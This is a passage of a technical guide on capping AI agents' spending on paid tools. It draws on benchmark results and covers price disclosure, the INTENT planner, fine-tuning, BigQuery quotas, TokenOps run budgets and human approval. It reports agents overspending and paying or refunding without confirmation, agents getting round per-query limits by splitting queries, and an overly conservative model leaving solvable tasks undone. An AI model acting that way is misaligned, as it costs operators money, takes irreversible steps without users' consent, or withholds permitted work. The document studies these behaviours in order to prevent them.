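6. **Compare the effect ledger with the actions the user wanted.** The operator should do this even for runs with no errors, since a request delivered twice produces none, and should wait until no request can still be in flight. If the ledger shows two charges, a person can refund one and tell the customer before the customer finds it on a bank statement.

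## Giving the agent prices and setting limits it cannot exceed

Idempotency keys stop a service from carrying out the same action twice, but an agent can still choose an expensive call when a cheap one would do. An operator can influence that choice by showing the agent prices, planning each run against a budget or training the model. Only limits enforced by software that the model does not control cap the bill, and they also block some useful work.

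### Showing the agent the prices

The easiest remedy is to write prices into the tool descriptions and report the agent's spending as it works. This saves a lot of money, but agents still overspend.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, tested the effect of showing agents prices on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. They gave each tool a random price between 5 and 50 credits and set a budget of 50 credits per task. When the models weren't shown prices, GPT-4.1 mini spent an average of 102.1 credits per task and GPT-5 nano spent 145.8. When they were shown every price and an updated balance after each call, the averages fell to 43.4 and 38.1, but GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget in 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano in 12.4%.

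In one of these runs, a user asked for Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent paid 38 credits for the cash flow and noted that it had 12 left. It then called a balance-sheet tool that cost 23.

Staying within a budget is easier than finding the cheapest sequence of tool calls. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested the second skill with simulated travel planning. An agent can complete each task with a chain of single-step tools, or use combined tools that do several steps at once. A combined tool costs slightly more or less than the single-step tools it replaces, so many sequences lead to the same answer at different prices. The agent sees the full price list.

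| Model | Steps in the task | Right answer | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 90% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 94% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 92% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 91% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 92% | 75% |

Models reach the right answer about as often on long tasks as on short ones, but they find the cheapest route much less often. One reason is that longer tasks have more routes to compare. If a combined tool exists for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task, a five-step task has 15 routes and an eight-step task has 127. Models that wrote out more of the possible routes before starting also found the cheapest one more often.

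The benchmark can also change prices during a run without announcing it. In the hardest version of this test, GPT-5 took the cheapest route in only 34.91% of tasks. A route that costs slightly too much counts the same as a wasteful one, so these scores don't show how much the models overspent.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested whether models search the web less as the price of a search rises. They gave models 500 questions and a notional $10,000, enough for 400 searches at $25 each or 200 at $50. Most models searched somewhat less as the price rose but still exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the budget. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 barely reacted to the price, and Gemma 3 27B often overspent even at more than $50 a search. When the prompt conveyed the cost only indirectly, every model failed to control its searches.

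Many of the models in these tests are small, and several date from 2025, so the best current agents may use prices better.

Somebody also has to keep the price list correct, because an outdated price can lead the agent to choose the wrong tool. Prices can also make agents too cautious. Liu and colleagues found that the more advanced reasoning model stayed within its budget more often, but they call it overly conservative because it left many solvable tasks unsolved.

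In the warehouse, the agent can't learn what its next query will cost from a description that gives the price as $6.25 per TiB. The query tool could do a dry run first and return the estimated cost, with a request to confirm or revise the query. An agent that sees "$12.50" beside an instruction to spend less than $1 would probably look for something cheaper than path B. The hundredfold difference in price should help, since the models in CostBench chose better when the gaps between prices were wider. But the agent could still confirm the expensive query.

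### Planning the rest of the run before paying

The agent that bought the cash flow for 38 credits went wrong before it overspent, because that purchase left too little for everything else. INTENT, the planner that Liu and colleagues propose, checks for this before each purchase. Its objective gives a run the score

*J* if the total cost is at most *B*, and 0 otherwise,

where *J* is the quality of the answer, between 0 and 1, and *B* is the budget. A perfect answer that goes one credit over budget scores nothing.

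The planner sits between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. The planner simulates the rest of the run. The agent chooses the later calls, and a small language model invents a plausible, successful result for each one, so the simulation costs no tool fees.
3. Another small model estimates the chance that each call will give the agent what it wants.
4. The planner divides each call's price by that chance, to allow for retries.
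5. It adds up these amounts and multiplies the total by a caution setting, γ.
6. It allows the proposed call if the agent can afford the call itself and the adjusted total fits the remaining budget. Otherwise it blocks the call and shows the agent the predicted calls, prices and chances, so that the agent can change its plan.

Suppose an agent has $50 to research a supplier and plans three calls.

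| Call | Price | Chance of success | Price divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit report, provider X | $20 | 25% | $80 |
| Company filings | $9 | 90% | $10 |
| News search | $6 | 50% | $12 |
| Total | $35 | | $102 |

With γ at 0.5, the value Liu and colleagues used, the adjusted total is $51. The planner blocks the credit report, even though the listed prices add up to only $35. The agent then switches to provider Y, whose report costs more, at $24, but works 80% of the time. The planner counts that report as $30, which lowers the total to $52 and the adjusted total to $26, so it allows the call.

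With γ at 1, the planner would block the new plan too, because $52 exceeds the budget. Dividing by the chance of success tends to overstate the cost, since a real agent may learn from a failed attempt or give up. A γ below 1 corrects for that but raises the risk of running out of money partway through.

In the request for Google's accounts, INTENT blocked the 38-credit tool because it had only a 35% chance of success. It also blocked a 7-credit substitute with a 2% chance. The agent then found a cash-flow tool for 9 credits and bought all three statements for 43 credits.

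The next table shows the share of tasks each set-up solved within the budget and its average time per task relative to an agent given no prices.

| Set-up | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | Time | GPT-5 nano: solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices | 19.1% | 1.00 | 18.1% | 1.00 |
| Prices and balance shown | 30.9% | 0.55 | 48.5% | 0.60 |
| Search that abandons unaffordable calls | 44.9% | 0.99 | 57.2% | 0.91 |
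| INTENT | 63.8% | 1.76 | 76.0% | 2.16 |

An exhaustive search found affordable solutions to about 82% of the tasks, so INTENT came close to the maximum with GPT-5 nano. Like every other method that refused unaffordable calls, it never overspent. Its planning helped the agent finish more tasks with the same money.

Much of that gain doesn't need a simulation. When Liu and colleagues turned off the look-ahead and applied the price-and-chance test only to the next call, GPT-4.1 mini still solved 60.2% of tasks. This simpler test is a sensible place to start for an operator who already knows how often each tool succeeds.

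The full planner takes more than three times as long per task as an agent that is only shown the prices. It also needs records of past tool calls to train its small models, though it performed well with a few thousand. Someone has to update those models as tools change. The prices in the experiment were random and the same for every call to a given tool, so the results don't show how well INTENT would handle a data warehouse where the price depends on the query.

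INTENT also deliberately lets the agent override a block by proposing the same call again straight away. The planner then treats the call as necessary and allows it if the remaining budget covers it, so that budget is the only firm limit.

That budget determines whether the planner would stop path B. With $1 per question, it would refuse the $12.50 query. With $20, it would probably let the query run, because its objective doesn't reward unspent money. An operator should therefore set the budget close to the price of an economical run, not at the most the company could afford.

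Wu and colleagues tried a simpler way of rationing calls. They trained a small classifier to read a model's internal state and predict whether the model needed help with a question, then used the available searches on the questions with the greatest predicted need. When the budget covered searches on 40% of the questions, this raised one Qwen3 model's score from 0.74 to 0.78 and Gemma 3's from 0.67 to 0.71, but left GPT-OSS-120B's at 0.72. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it suits models that the operator hosts. It also treats all searches as equally expensive, so it could not choose between paths A and B.

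### Training on what tools do

Training can build careful habits into the model itself. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 6,000 correct runs with their simulated office tools and 15,000 public examples of tool use. On new office tasks of the same kinds, its success rate rose from 53% to 99%. The number of deletions and messages it failed to confirm fell from 94 to zero.

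On harder office tasks, success rose from 52% to 81% after training, but some bad habits remained. Neither the original nor the trained model ever asked which of two people with the same first name the user meant. In one set of 45 meeting requests, the trained model invited the wrong person 22 times.

The online shop was a stricter test because the model had never trained on its tools. The table compares several versions of the model on 547 shop tasks.

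| Version | Tasks completed | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on office tools | 82.6% | 24 |
| Same, with each tool's effects in its description | 83.9% | 19 |
| Same as the second row, plus examples of declining unsuitable tools | 73.9% | 64 |
| Second row, then trained to prefer correct actions to mistakes | 67.1% | 5 |

The model's efficiency carried over to the new tools better than its caution did. The office-trained model completed more tasks with fewer unnecessary calls, but it was more than three times as likely to take an irreversible step without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych think it had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. When each tool's description stated its effects, the number of unconfirmed steps fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

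The problem was worst in buying tasks, where the trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks, depending on the version. If the user then objected to the wording of the answer, the model could pay again.

Three other small models showed the same pattern after training, with unconfirmed steps rising from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. The untrained versions had low counts partly because they completed far fewer shop tasks and so had fewer chances to pay for anything.

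The training took only about ten hours on one graphics processor. Testing takes more effort, because an operator has to recheck the agent's caution with every new tool. The most careful version in the table also completed the fewest tasks.

This training would not teach an agent to avoid path B, because none of the effect types includes a price. It could even encourage path B by teaching the agent to skip look-ups that don't affect the final records, such as those on path A. An operator would need to train the agent on examples of checking a query's price before running it, and Kovalenko and Redchych did not use any.

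### Limits that act before the call

A limit holds only if software checks it before the call and the agent cannot change it. The table shows several controls for the warehouse, with settings that allow path A.

| Control | Path A | Path B | Useful work it may hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion bytes per query, or about 28 cents | Runs | Fails before any charge | A total for all 100 weeks |
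| 25 TiB a day for the project, or about $156 | All 1,000 questions run | Stops after 12 questions and $150 | Every other query in the project that day |
| $1 per run, including warehouse fees | Runs | Stops before the query | An investigation that needs many queries |
| $1 per run, counting model fees only | Runs | Runs and costs $12.50 | Runs with long reasoning |
| Approval for any call over $1 | Runs | Waits for a person | Expensive queries, until someone answers |
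| Email alert from a billing budget | Runs | Runs, and the email comes later | None |

BigQuery's per-query limit is a setting called maximum bytes billed. According to Google Cloud, BigQuery estimates how much data a query will read and, if the estimate exceeds the limit, fails the query without charging for it. The error message includes the number of bytes the query would have needed, so the agent can also see how large its query was. The operator should set the limit in the tool's code, because an agent that can set the limit can also raise it.

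On clustered tables the estimate is an upper bound, so BigQuery may refuse a query that would have cost less than the limit. The limit in the table would also block a reasonable request for the total over all 100 weeks, which costs 62.5 cents even if the query reads only two columns. The company could offer a separate tool with a higher limit for such requests.

An agent can get around a per-query limit by sending many small queries, as the Argo-Bench runs showed. A daily quota limits the total. Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas* explains that a company can limit how much data a project, or each user within it, processes in a day. If a query would exceed the quota, BigQuery refuses to run it. The default is 200 TiB a day for a project and unlimited for a user. Under the project default, BigQuery stops Path B after 100 full scans, which cost $1,250. Path B can reach $12,500 a day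 only if the company has raised that default.

When a project's quota runs out, BigQuery stops working for everyone in that project until midnight Pacific Time, so an agent that uses up the quota could lock out the finance department. Giving the agent its own project is safer than relying on a user-level quota, which sets the same limit for every person and automated account in a project. The operator must also keep the agent's account out of other projects because, as Google Cloud notes, someone who hits a quota can run the query from another project that has access to the data. These quotas apply only to customers who pay by the amount of data scanned. Customers who buy processing capacity can instead limit how much of it the agent's project uses.

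### One budget for the whole run

A daily quota can still let one bad run use up the whole day's money. Microsoft built TokenOps to apply a budget to each run, even when the run involves several agents or services. Every call carries the run's identifier, and a shared ledger keeps the running total. Before each call, TokenOps compares the total with the budget and applies fixed rules:

- **At about 80% of the budget**, it moves the agent to a cheaper model, shortens the prompt or tells the agent to answer from what it already has.
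- **If the next call might not fit**, it limits the length of the model's reply or stops the run.
- **At the budget**, it refuses every later call until an operator resumes the run.

Other rules catch loops. If the agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same result, TokenOps first inserts a correction and then stops the run. Microsoft kept language models out of these decisions so that the agent would not decide whether to stop itself.

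Spending by all agents has to be counted in one total. In an early version, a research agent and a summarising agent each kept their own count, so a $2 budget let them spend $4 between them. Every test passed because neither agent's own count exceeded $2.

In 27 trials, TokenOps cut average spending per run from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the share of runs that finished within the limit from 67% to 96%. The trials were few, and Microsoft compared TokenOps only with runs that had no controls. The figures don't measure whether the answers were correct, which TokenOps cannot check. Stopping a run that was about to succeed wastes the money already spent on it, so TokenOps tries to redirect a run before halting it.

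Checking the shared total before every call adds a short delay. By default, TokenOps avoids this delay by reading a local copy and updating the shared ledger afterwards, so agents running at the same time could together exceed the limit. An operator who needs a firm limit should use the stricter mode.

As Microsoft describes it, TokenOps calculates a run's cost from the text that the model reads and writes. Path B makes fewer model calls than path A, so it would look cheaper. The company would have to add the warehouse fees to the ledger before each query starts. Suppose a run has a $1 limit and the agent sends three 40-cent queries at once. If the ledger records charges only afterwards, each query appears affordable and the run costs $1.20. If the software first reserves each query's dry-run estimate, it allows two queries and refuses the third. It can replace the estimates with the billed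 amounts later.

Some controls limit waste without tracking spending. AWS's *AGENTCOST04-BP03 Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results* recommends rejecting malformed calls before they reach a paid service, limiting retries in each session and cutting off a tool that fails too often. These controls would help with an agent stuck in a loop of errors, but they would not stop path B, because its calls are valid and succeed.

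AWS also recommends storing tool results and reusing them for similar requests. This saves money on repeated questions, but queries for last week's total and this week's total differ only in their dates, and a cache that treats them as the same would return a wrong number. A company that uses such a cache for its orders should require the dates to match exactly.

### Why a budget alert is not a limit

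Many companies already have a billing budget. On Google Cloud, a budget compares charges with a planned amount and emails people when spending passes a threshold, but it doesn't stop any queries. The email can also come late, because charges often reach the billing system hours after the query.

Suppose the company has raised its daily quota, set an email alert at $200 and sees charges four hours late. The agent answers 1,000 questions a day at a steady rate and always takes path B. It spends the first $200 in 23 minutes. By the time the email goes out, the agent has spent nearly $2,100 more, and it keeps spending until somebody reads the email and switches it off.

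If the alert triggered an automatic shut-off, nobody would have to step in, but the shut-off would still rely on delayed data. Microsoft makes the same point about monthly caps that act on a total known only after the run that overspent has finished. An alert is still useful as a check on the other limits because it may reveal charges missing from the run's ledger.

### Approval for steps nobody can undo

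A spending limit doesn't protect against a cheap call that does serious damage, such as deleting a customer's records. Software can hold these calls until a person approves them. The shop results show why developers should build in this hold instead of relying on the agent to ask.

The person should approve the exact call, including the recipient and the amount. In the airline case where the agent quoted $69 and the system charged $209, a stored approval for $69 would have let the software refuse the higher charge. Each approval should work only once and be tied to one idempotency key, so that an agent can't use it to pay again after a complaint about its wording.

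Approval takes time, and a run may stall if nobody answers. Asking too often is also dangerous, because a person who sees a thousand requests a day will probably stop reading them. The company can avoid this by requiring approval only for irreversible calls and those above a set price. With a $1 threshold, path A would need no approval, while someone would see path B's $12.50 estimate and could ask for a cheaper query.

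### An order of work for deployment

Showing the agent prices is the easiest remedy to try, but an operator should set firm limits first, because they work even if the agent ignores the prices.

1. **Restrict the agent's access.** Give it a separate project and an account without permission to change records it only needs to read. Set a daily quota there.
2. **Limit each call.** Put the maximum in the tool's code and return the estimated price whenever the software refuses a call.
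3. **Require approval** for irreversible calls and for unusually expensive ones.
4. **Show the prices.** Add them to the tool descriptions, return an estimate before each paid query, and name someone to keep the list up to date.
5. **Set a limit for each run.** Measure what correct runs cost on a sample of real tasks, including the difficult ones, and set the limit a little above the most expensive run that was worth its price. Count tool fees as well as model fees.
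6. **Try to break the limits.** Send the full-table query on purpose, split it into small queries, and run two agents on one budget at the same time.
7. **Review what the limits refuse.** If they often block useful work, raise them or provide a separate tool for large jobs. If the agent keeps proposing calls that it can't afford, consider a planner or further training.
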